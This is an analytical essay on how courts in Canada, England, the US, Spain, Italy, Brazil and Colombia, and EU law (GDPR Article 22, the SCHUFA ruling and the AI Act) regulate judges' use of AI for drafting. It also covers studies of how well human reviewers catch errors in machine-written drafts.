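On 20 October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council replaced its 2024 guidelines for federally appointed judges, who include those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, describes three categories of use. Judges may use AI for help with drafting, for summaries that they then verify, for chronologies of undisputed facts and for improving the form of their own text. High-risk uses, which require independent verification, include spotting inconsistencies in the evidence, identifying the usual range of sentences or damages, and translating preliminary reasons. The Council prohibits judges from using AI to settle questions of law or fact, assess credibility, exercise discretion, or decide guilt or sentence. They may not put court documents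 into tools that the court does not control.

Both sets of guidance apply to a Superior Court judge in Montreal who wants software to translate her draft reasons. The Council gives qualified permission, but her own chief justice advises against it, so she can satisfy both only by following the stricter advice. The two differ partly in purpose. The Council's first edition aimed to raise awareness of the risks, whereas the second, as Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, encourages judges to use AI within limits. The Council's guidance also reaches further than Quebec's. In Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, a survey that preceded the new edition, eleven courts reported that the Council's principles shape their judges' approach.

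In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) covers judges, tribunal members, and their clerks, assistants and other support staff. It lists summarising as a potentially useful task for AI and advises against using AI for research that the judge cannot verify independently or for legal analysis. Neither list mentions drafting judgments. A judge who has decided the debt claim and wants AI to write two pages of reasons therefore has to work out whether this is writing or legal analysis, and it is probably both.

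The English guidance discourages using AI for legal analysis on the grounds that current public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment dates from October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. As the objection weakens, the English judiciary will have to decide whether it would accept convincing analysis from a machine. Quebec's chief justices have already decided that they would not, because their objection applies however good the software becomes.

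The English guidance is most useful on review. Judges "must always read the underlying documents", whatever an AI tool has produced about the case. Most other rules require judges only to verify the software's output, which does not address what the software left out.

New York's court system has a policy that binds every judge and court employee, and a committee of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics provides further advice. According to Williams's summary of the committee's position, a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. In the debt claim, the judge may decide on $6,000 and let the software write the justification.

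The binding policy makes that permission hard to use. It treats general-purpose AI tools, on both public and private models, as unsuitable for legal writing and research because they may fabricate citations and analysis. The courts' technology division approves products only as technologically safe, not as suitable for a particular task. A New York judge may therefore delegate drafting in principle, but has no official assurance that a tool can do it well. Williams argues that the courts are using training and review duties to make up for missing evidence about error rates, leaving judges to improvise their own tests.

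The federal courts have issued less detailed guidance. In July 2025 the Administrative Office of the US Courts circulated interim guidance from a judiciary task force. The task force cautioned judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and told users to review and verify AI output. It left individual courts to set their own policies. In the federal survey five months later, some judges still reported having no policy.

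### Rules with the force of law in Spain, Italy, Brazil and Colombia

Spain's Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 lets software draft more than any other rule discussed here does. It separates automated actions, such as numbering the pages of a file, from "assisted" ones, in which the justice system's software generates all or part of a complex document that may support a judicial decision. The software may produce a draft only when the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it. The draft becomes a decision only when the competent person, who for a judgment is the judge, validates the final text under his or her own responsibility.

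The decree-law requires an electronic signature in addition to validation, so a Spanish litigant could argue that a judge who signed a draft without reading it had not validated it. But the decree-law does not define validation or explain how anyone would show that it was missing. If a judge validates a text simply by clicking the button that signs it, validation is not a separate requirement.

In January 2026 Spain's judicial council, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial, issued an instruction that partly specifies what validation requires. Judges may not let AI systems replace them in assessing facts or evidence, or in interpreting and applying the law, and they must personally review any generated draft in full. The instruction regulates how judges work but does not amend the decree-law's conditions for a valid decision.

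Article 15 of Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting the ruling. It does not regulate drafts. Until the European Union's AI Act is fully in effect, AI systems used in the ordinary courts need the justice ministry's authorisation. Whether an Italian judge may let an authorised system write her reasons depends on how one reads "every decision". If choosing between two grounds for rejecting a receipt is a decision on the evidence, the judge must make that choice herself, and the software may only put it into words. The article does not require a record of what she left to the software.

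In Resolution 615/2025, Brazil's Conselho Nacional de Justiça, which supervises all the country's courts except the Supreme Court, allows judges and staff to use language models as auxiliary tools. They may not let a tool decide autonomously, without the judge's guidance, verification and review, and the judge remains fully responsible for the ruling. If they use generative AI to help write a ruling, the judge may choose whether to mention it there, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

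The resolution also sorts uses by risk, and this nearly matches the last two degrees of help. Producing text to support a ruling is low-risk if the judge supervises it, decides the final version and gives the instructions it is based on, especially on the merits. Reaching conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts is high-risk, which is allowed but requires more assessment and monitoring. Using Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS is low-risk if the judge states her view of the receipt before asking for the reasoning. If she asks for the reasoning first, the use is arguably high-risk, unless choosing a model ruling counts as an instruction.

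In December 2024, Colombia's Consejo Superior de la Judicatura adopted the guidelines for judges and court staff that the Constitutional Court had ordered in the Cartagena case. UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published a year later for courts worldwide, set out fifteen principles, including human oversight and auditability. UNESCO's guidelines are not binding, but a country without its own rules can adopt them as a starting point.

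### Records and consequences

| Rule | Who it covers | Review of AI output | Record of AI use | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec guidelines | Judges of all four levels of court | Check all content against the source | Only a question in an optional checklist | Recommendations; no sanction stated |
| Canadian Judicial Council | Federally appointed judges | Independent verification of high-risk uses | Individual use generally needs no disclosure | Guidelines |
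| England and Wales | Judges, tribunal members and staff | Check accuracy; read the underlying documents | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Guidance; no sanction stated |
| New York | Judges and court employees | Independent validation before relying on output | None in the committee's advice, as Williams reports it | Binding policy, with advice from a committee |
| US federal courts | Federal judges and staff | Review and verify | Left largely to local policy | Interim guidance |
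| Spain | Judges, prosecutors and court clerks | Validate the final text | None in the article on assisted actions | Decree-law; an unvalidated draft is no decision |
| Italy | Judges | Judge makes every decision on law and evidence | None in Article 15 | Statute; Article 15 names no sanction |
| Brazil | Judges and staff outside the Supreme Court | Verify and revise | Automatic internal log | Binding resolution |
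| Colombia | Judges and staff | Verify | Judges must not conceal use | Guidelines; a ruling made without a judge's assessment is invalid |

Brazil's automatic log is the only record here that does not depend on the judge's memory or goodwill. It can establish that a judge used the court's tool on a particular ruling, which the appeal judges in Esquel could only infer from a line left in the text by mistake. But users of ASSIS copy the draft out and edit it elsewhere, so a log of the tool alone would not capture their changes. It would also miss a chatbot used on a personal phone. Nor can a log show whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool. Quebec's checklist asks about this, and whether she kept a trace of that earlier work. A few dated lines, such as "receipt genuine, but borrower has not shown which loan it concerns", would be better evidence of independent judgment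 than any record of software use. The chief justices stress, however, that a judge may ignore the checklist.

Spain and Colombia are unusual in stating when a ruling fails, and both do so only where the judge's own contribution is missing. Elsewhere, a party who discovers a breach must rely on the general law of appeals. Lee expects a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail the reasonable-person test in Cojocaru. That seems too confident, since the largely copied judgment in that case passed the test.

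The Quebec guidelines could still help such a party indirectly. The reasonable person in the Canadian test knows all the circumstances, and in Quebec these now include a published warning from the chief justices that AI must not formulate a judge's reasons. That person may be more likely to think that a judge who ignored the warning had not done her own work. Chubut's highest court would reject this argument, since it held that a breach of its AI directives creates no new ground of nullity. Canadian courts have not yet ruled on the argument.

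A court annulled the arbitration award in ARIHQ v. Santé Québec under general law, without needing a rule on AI. Barry Sookman (2026) traces the annulment to the maxim that whoever decides must hear, which Chief Justice Hughes applied to the Secretary of Agriculture in 1936. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* attributes it to the reliance on invented authorities, which had undermined the integrity of the process, and not to any finding on whether using AI is itself a ground for annulment. The invented authorities gave the court evidence of a breach, which a party facing a well-checked machine draft would lack.

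### Can software write the reasons without shaping the result?

New York's advice assumes that a judge can hand over the drafting and still make the decision. The objection is that whoever chooses the reasons decides part of the case. Suppose the judge in the debt claim tells the software to order payment of the full $10,000. The software could justify that sum in at least three ways: the receipt is forged, it is genuine but concerns another loan, or the borrower has failed to prove which loan it concerns.

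The borrower owes $10,000 in all three versions, but his position differs in each. The first labels him a forger, which could lead to prosecution. The second implies that he has already paid $4,000 towards the other loan, which he could point out if the lender sues him over it. The third leaves both matters open. His arguments on appeal would also differ. A handwriting expert might help him challenge the first version but not the second. If the judge specified only the sum, she left the choice among these consequences to the software.

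Defenders of machine drafting can reply that a judge who reads the draft is free to strike out the word "forgery", and that the software may explain a decision better than she would. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a commentary on the ARIHQ ruling, argues that in public administration, generative AI could help officials give more transparent and intelligible reasons than they would unaided. But it also warns of the lazy decision-maker who lets the software decide. And a judge can correct a draft only if she notices that a choice was made, which is difficult when the draft explains why the receipt concerns another loan and does not mention the other two explanations.

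A judge can settle the grounds as well as the result before the software writes anything. She might instruct it to order repayment of $10,000 because the borrower has not proved which loan the receipt concerns, and to make no finding on forgery. The software then chooses little beyond the wording, and she can check the draft against her instructions point by point. The distinction between drafting and deciding is workable on these terms. Brazil comes close to requiring this by making the text rest on the judge's instructions on the merits, though a bare instruction to allow the claim might also satisfy that condition. New York's formula does not specify how much the judge must settle first. The Shenzhen judges who decide first and generate the reasoning afterwards would comply with that formula only if "judgment" means just the result.

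This method saves less time than asking for a complete ruling, because working out the grounds is often the slow part. It also assumes that the judge is clear about her grounds before she writes, which is not always true in a hard case. A judge who usually discovers what she thinks by writing would do better to draft the disputed passages herself and leave the procedural history to the software.

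The same problem arises earlier, when the software summarises the file. Quebec's guidelines try to solve it by distinguishing two kinds of selection. Descriptive selection restates what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a form the judge can check against the source. Normative selection determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, and only the judge may do it. Shniger calls the distinction unworkable, and he has a point about any real summary. Software that reduces two hours of testimony to one page has to leave most of it out, which means treating some of it as less important. A complete list of the documents in the file, with dates and authors, would be purely descriptive, but judges need less help with that.

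Shniger also objects that the guidelines give up one of AI's strengths, pointing out inconsistencies. The Canadian Judicial Council's approach seems more sensible here. If software flags a mismatch between the date on the receipt and the date in the borrower's statement, the judge can check it in a minute and decide which date is right. The risk is that the software misses a mismatch and she assumes there is none. Using it to identify a range of damages, which the Council also allows with verification, is riskier. The judge can confirm that each case in the range is real, but if the software left out the highest awards, her figure may be lower as a result, even though she chose it herself.

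Quebec's remedy is for the judge to check all generated content against the recording, the transcript or the original document. The chief justices concede that this can cancel out the time saved. The check also still starts from what the software included. The English duty to read the underlying documents avoids that weakness. A judge who has read the receipt, the loan agreement and both sides' pleadings can tell whether a summary is slanted, and can use even a poor one to find her way around the file.

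## When does European law treat a signed decision as automated?

Court rules rarely help a litigant when a judge has signed a draft without reading it, but in the European Union, data-protection law might. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order to pay $10,000 clearly has legal effects, but it is less clear whether a decision signed by a judge can be "solely" automated.

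The article permits fully automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. A borrower sued by a lender has no contract with the court and has not agreed to let software decide, so only legal authorisation could apply. The authorising law must contain safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to challenge the decision.

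### How a credit score became a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, read Article 22 broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data-protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she took the authority to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was already an automated decision.

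The CJEU checked three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court held that this can include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. The score met this condition because it was a form of profiling, which means evaluating someone's personal characteristics automatically. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

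The judges also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to supply that information, and the bank generally wouldn't have it to give.

The CJEU located the decision at a stage before bank employees receive the scores, where no human took part, and never examined how carefully those employees consider them. The result therefore depends on a factual finding about how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The ruling sets no threshold, and what "draws strongly" means in practice remains an open question (Mondaq).

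### A draft that the judge nearly always signs

If a court's software proposes a judgment in every debt claim and the judges sign 97 percent of the proposals unchanged, then by the logic of SCHUFA the proposal is the decision, even though a judge signs it afterwards. The argument about gaps in protection also applies well to courts, because if a signature were always enough, a court could avoid Article 22 by having someone sign whatever the software produced. And if a private company supplied the software, the judge might know no more about why it disregarded the receipt than the bank knew about how the score was calculated.

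The 97 percent figure doesn't by itself show that judges draw strongly on the software, however. A judge who tells the software to order payment of $6,000 will sign nearly every draft because the drafts carry out her own decision. Even when the draft comes first, she may accept most drafts because most debt claims are simple and the drafts are right. A better measure of reliance would be how often judges correct a draft that contains a serious mistake.

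A draft judgment on the debt claim also differs from a credit score because it concerns what the borrower has already done, while the score predicts what a person will do. Article 22 covers automated processing "including" profiling, so it is not limited to predictions. But the CJEU relied on profiling to find the second condition met, and the GDPR's preamble describes the decisions as evaluating personal aspects such as reliability or economic situation. A draft criminal sentence based on a defendant's predicted risk of reoffending would fit that description much better than a draft judgment about a receipt. The borrower also gets written reasons and can appeal, which the woman in SCHUFA could not do against her score. Because the GDPR protects only natural persons, a lender that is a company could not invoke Article 22.

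A more direct argument does not rely on SCHUFA. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities took the view that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 through token human involvement. The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. A judge has the authority and usually the competence, but if she signed the order for $10,000 without opening the file, she did not consider the data. Under the regulators' criteria, the judgment itself would then be solely automated.

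These criteria are close to the process test. SCHUFA could also apply to a judge who reads every file but still follows the software almost every time. Applied that strictly, it would treat some decisions the judge really made as automated, which is a good reason to prefer the regulators' criteria for courts. Under those criteria, however, the borrower still has the problem of proving that the judge never opened the file.

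### Enforcing data-protection law against a court

The woman in SCHUFA started by complaining to a regulator. The borrower can't do the same, because Article 55 of the GDPR protects judicial independence by denying regulators any power over courts acting in their judicial capacity. Courts must still obey the GDPR, and a country can have a body within its judiciary supervise them. But Article 23 allows national legislatures to restrict many of the GDPR's rights, including those in Article 22, where this is necessary and proportionate to protect judicial independence and court proceedings.

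The borrower's remaining option is to appeal against the judgment. SCHUFA would help with this, because the CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned does not invoke it. But Article 22 does not provide that a decision made in breach of it is void, so the appeal court would have to work out the consequence from national procedure. A European court could not dismiss a breach of the GDPR as easily as Chubut's highest court dismissed a breach of its AI directives, since EU law takes precedence over national law.

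Criminal courts come under a separate instrument, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exception for consent or contract. A conviction has an adverse legal effect, so a defendant in Payalef's position could rely on the national law that implements the article. He would have to persuade the court that "solely" has the same meaning as in the GDPR, the only instrument the Court of Justice interpreted in SCHUFA. The directive also excludes courts acting in their judicial capacity from supervision by data protection regulators.

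### Why the AI Act treats drafting tools as high-risk

Under Article 22, a judge's genuine review takes a decision outside the prohibition. The EU's AI Act instead regulates the tool, and a judge's review does not affect whether the tool is classed as high-risk. High-risk systems include those intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), helping with either task is enough, and a provider cannot avoid the classification merely by requiring a human to take part.

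The EU AI Act allows high-risk systems but requires providers and users to control their dangers, which for courts include bias, error and opacity. Recital 61, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, states that AI may support judges but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret the Act's articles but creates no duty itself, and no article makes a judgment void because a judge relied too heavily on software.

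A provider can still claim an exemption if its tool falls within the class but does not materially influence decisions. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces the text of Article 6(3), which exempts tools for narrow procedural tasks and tools that improve the result of a completed human activity. Preparatory tasks can also qualify. A tool that profiles people never does. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, an online guide, applies these rules to the tools that courts use:

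| Tool | Commission's draft position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts reasons or decisions from the case file | High-risk | Helps interpret and apply the law |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts, and suggests how they apply | High-risk | Influences the decision |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Exempt | Procedural and preparatory |
| Improves the style of a judge's own text | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
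| Checks a judge's draft for facts it has not addressed | Exempt | Improves completed human work |
| Lists the dates of events in the evidence | Outside | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Transcribes hearings or anonymises rulings | Outside | Technical or administrative |

In the debt claim, a tool that writes two pages of reasons for the judge's figure of $6,000 is therefore high-risk, and so is one that proposes the amount. Rio de Janeiro's ASSIS would be high-risk in the EU even if the judge stated her view of the receipt first, although Brazil ranks that use as low-risk. A supplier could not avoid this classification by selling the fact-finding, precedent search and text generation tools as separate modules, because the European Commission assesses them together if their combined output influences the decision.

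Summaries are harder to classify. Software that selects the key arguments from a transcript may fall within the class, but software that lists events documented in the evidence does not. This distinction has the same weakness as Quebec's distinction between descriptive and normative selection, because a list of events can also leave out the receipt. The exemption for checking a finished draft makes more sense, because such a tool could alert the judge to a receipt she had forgotten. But the exemption covers only improvements to completed *human* work, so a program that checks a draft written by software should arguably not qualify.

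The largest gap concerns general chatbots. Classification depends on the purpose the provider offers the tool for, so a chatbot not offered for judicial work, like the one the Cartagena judge consulted, may fall outside the high-risk class even when a judge uses it on a case. Article 25 of the Act narrows this gap by imposing the provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A court that sets up a general model to draft judgments would probably take on these duties, but it is unclear whether a judge who types in a single question would.

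Tools for the parties' lawyers also fall outside the high-risk class. The winning side can therefore give the judge a draft order generated by an AI system that need not meet any of the high-risk requirements. Tools for court-appointed experts may fall within the class, since these experts work on the court's instructions. Criminal courts count as both judicial and law-enforcement authorities, so the Act's separate list for law enforcement also applies to them. That list includes tools for evaluating evidence and predicting reoffending.

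These classifications could change. The guidelines are a draft, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission.

### What human oversight will require, and when

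Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

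A judge already meets most of these conditions by virtue of her office. She can always refuse a draft, and a training course can teach her about automation bias. But she may know about the bias and still not resist it, and neither article requires her to read the file or sets a minimum time for review. A court could formally comply and still give each judge so many cases that she has only a few minutes for each draft. The English guidance is not binding, but it sets a higher standard because it instructs judges to read the underlying documents.

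These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules for the class that includes court tools now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that providers can use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management.

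From December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems, including public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A court could use the assessment to decide how many drafts a judge can properly review in a day.

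### Payment orders that nobody reviews first

European law already accepts court orders that no judge has examined on the merits. In Germany's order-for-payment procedure, a creditor submits a standard application, which a computer can process, and the court sends the debtor an order without checking whether the debt exists. The debtor has two weeks to object and need not give a reason. If the debtor objects, either side can have the dispute moved to ordinary proceedings. Otherwise, the creditor can obtain an enforceable order, which the debtor has two more weeks to contest. The EU's procedure for cross-border debts allows 30 days for an objection and expressly permits automated examination of the application.

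In the debt claim, the lender could apply for an order for $10,000, and the borrower could stop it by returning a form. The lender would then have to prove the claim to a judge, who would look at the receipt for the first time. This right to object replaces review before the order with human review of the claims that someone disputes. It also fits Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law, because a single objection brings in a human, lets the debtor state his case and challenges the order. But it depends on the debtor to act, so a borrower who never opens the letter or does not understand it may have to pay the full $10,000 despite his receipt.

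An appeal does not offer the same protection against a machine-drafted judgment. A borrower can object without giving grounds, and the lender must then prove the debt. On appeal, the borrower has to show what the judge got wrong, often at considerable cost and sometimes only on points of law. A court therefore cannot justify unread judgments in disputed cases by pointing to the right of appeal.

The AI Act does not suit this procedure well. The Commission's guide classes AI that drafts payment orders as high-risk, even where nobody disputes the debt, because the draft is so close to the decision. But software that only follows fixed rules written by people generally falls outside the Act's definition of AI. A conventional program that issues orders without a judge may therefore fall outside the Act, even though a language model that drafts the same order for a judge to sign is covered. The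 debtor's right to object would protect him in both cases.

### No ruling yet on a court's own use of AI

The CJEU has not yet decided whether a judge may rely on AI to draft or decide a case. Its first case on generative AI concerns copyright, as McDermott reports in *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (2026). Two other references invoke the AI Act. One comes from a Bulgarian dispute over unpaid telephone bills, in which the customer argued that the company's automatic fee calculation was an automated decision, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). Adam Leon Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) notes that both rely on Article 86 and argues that neither can succeed on that basis yet.

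The closest ruling concerns software that assigns judges to cases. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes how a Warsaw court released a judge from cases already assigned to her and a random allocation system selected her replacement. The justice minister had developed the system, and neither the parties nor the judge could inspect its source code. The Warsaw court cited recital 61 in its questions to the CJEU, although a random number generator is not obviously AI.

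On 15 October 2026, the CJEU held that judges selected in this way still form an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the court also wanted the system to run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. The ruling shows that the CJEU will accept software in the administration of justice without a human checking each result. It offers little guidance on machine-drafted judgments, because a judgment, unlike a fair draw, needs reasons.

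An earlier ruling, in a 2022 case about screening airline passengers, is more relevant to reasons. The CJEU warned that because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective judicial remedy. Training slides for judges from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2025) quote the passage when discussing AI in the courts. A borrower could argue that he is in the same position if the software's actual grounds for disregarding his receipt are unknown. The court could answer that, unlike the passenger, he has a judgment with written reasons that he can challenge.

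## How well do people check machine drafts?

Rules that allow a judge to sign a machine's text depend on the judge catching its mistakes. Williams points out that two rates matter: how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are necessary because a judge who rejected every draft would catch every error. Researchers have measured these rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but those studying legal AI have mostly counted the tools' mistakes without testing whether people notice them. The closest evidence from courts comes from an experiment on default judgments in Los Angeles and a randomised trial among judges in Pakistan. Medical researchers have tested reviewers more directly, using AI-written messages and notes that doctors review.

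### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a claim, an American court can rule for the plaintiff by default. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, defendants respond in only 6 percent of debt collection cases, so usually only the court's staff can notice a defective claim. They receive up to 30,000 requests for default judgments each year. The court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements against files that average 55 pages.

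Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first measured how well courts review requests for default judgment without AI. Law students re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that purchases unpaid debts to collect them. At least three students checked each case independently, spending about 14 minutes each. By majority view, 4 percent of the cases had a defect, such as an expired time limit, that should have prevented judgment. In 10 percent the court should have awarded less, and 32 percent contained errors that the debt buyer should have had to correct first. About half the sample came from requests for judgment regardless of outcome, and the court had granted all 92 of these, including six with a fatal defect. Human review can therefore be close to a formality even without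 machine drafts.

The team then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it searches the file, extracts relevant quotations and confirms that they appear in the documents before recommending "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with links to the highlighted passages. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The team randomly chose which students could use the assistant.

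| Measure | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on last payment date and time limit | 78% | 88% |
| Correct on the balance the original lender wrote off | 86% | 95% |
| Caught fatal defects (11 instances) | 73% | 82% |
| Accepted claims that had no fatal defect | 82% | 91% |
| Caught excessive requests (18 instances) | 61% | 94% |
| Caught defects in the debtor's address (19 instances) | 68% | 63% |

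Averaged across requirements, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by about a quarter. The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages for one fact, because checking a highlighted passage is quicker than finding it. The evidence that it helps people catch bad claims is weaker. Students caught one more fatal defect out of eleven, and much of the overall gain came from their no longer rejecting sound claims.

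Worledge and colleagues also looked for automation bias. The students overrode most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted a few on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. These losses were smaller than the gains from following good advice. On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

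The students were new to the task, had more than twice the court's usual time per case and used the tool for a single session. Experienced staff might spot more of its errors, or they might stop checking after months of mostly good advice. The team plans a year-long study with the court, which should help settle this. The assistant also answers narrow questions about what a file contains. It could report that a lender had filed no proof of the balance, but deciding whether the borrower's receipt is for this loan requires judging whom to believe.

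### A randomised trial among Pakistani judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, tested a drafting and research chatbot with 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in Pakistan. They built it on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the chatbot and a three-week course on using it, 180 to receive the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to receive only the general course. Judges who took the chatbot course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot but took the general course.

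Court output is recorded only by district, so the researchers compared districts with more and fewer trained judges. A district with the median share of trained judges, about 20 percent, resolved some 1,848 more cases a year than it would have with none, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals per resolved case did not rise. The researchers assessed quality by having a language model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59 percent of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and the tailored course, and in 42 percent for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers assessed a sample, and their judgments matched the model's about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's.

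These are the best results so far for AI in working courts, but none of them measures how often judges caught the chatbot's errors. Someone who compares two opinions without the case files cannot tell that one of them ignores a receipt. An appeal happens only if a party notices the mistake and can afford to challenge it, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear in the records.

There is some reason for caution, because in about a fifth of the logged prompts judges asked the chatbot to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an opinion or order without much input of their own. The tailored course led judges to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are more likely and checking takes longer. Mehmood and colleagues have evidence, then, that training changes what judges delegate, which may matter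 as much as how carefully they review the result.

### Why risk scores are a poor guide to drafts

Most research on judges and AI concerns risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this work in *Man and Machine* and found little sign that judges defer to the scores. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, yet they made about as many mistakes about reoffending as judges who did not see them. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced sentencing less over time. In one laboratory experiment, participants who saw an algorithm's prediction changed their own in only 7 percent of cases.

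Overriding an algorithm's score is not necessarily good judgment. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it, and others did worse. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial.

Deference may also depend on how officials receive the score. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with a score for prisoners' risk of reoffending 3.2 percent of the time, although only about two in ten prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. The officials see the assessment first, then click to confirm or modify it, without recording a view of their own. Correct low-risk ratings could explain part of the agreement. Still, this procedure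 is close to signing a proposed judgment.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reassuring findings on over-reliance should not be carried over to draft judgments, because their review left out document drafting. They also note that a prediction can be compared with what the defendant later does, while the legal correctness of an opinion is much harder to measure. A judge can ignore a risk score without extra work or delay, but if she rejects a draft she has to write another one or wait for a new version. A draft also retells the facts in the file, so she may learn from it which ones seem to matter, whereas a score leaves the file as it was. She can compare a score, which is a single claim, with her own impression of the defendant, but two pages on a disputed receipt contain dozens of claims, any of which may be wrong.

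### Unread drafts and unnoticed errors

A judge may approve a bad draft because she does not read it, because she reads it and misses the error, or because it leads her to a conclusion she would not have reached alone. Most experiments on reviewing machine-written prose come from medicine, where doctors approve AI-written replies to patients much as judges approve draft rulings.

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-written replies, four of which contained errors known to the researchers. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies. For each faulty reply, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and only one doctor addressed all four. Yet 90 percent called the drafts trustworthy.

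Some of the doctors may hardly have read the drafts. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, seven to nine doctors (35 to 45 percent) sent each faulty reply unedited. Since 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal with the error in each reply, between four and eight must have changed something else and left the error in. Appeal judges in the older cases on borrowed text took small changes to a party's draft as a sign of independent thought, but the doctors in Biro's study often made changes and still missed the error.

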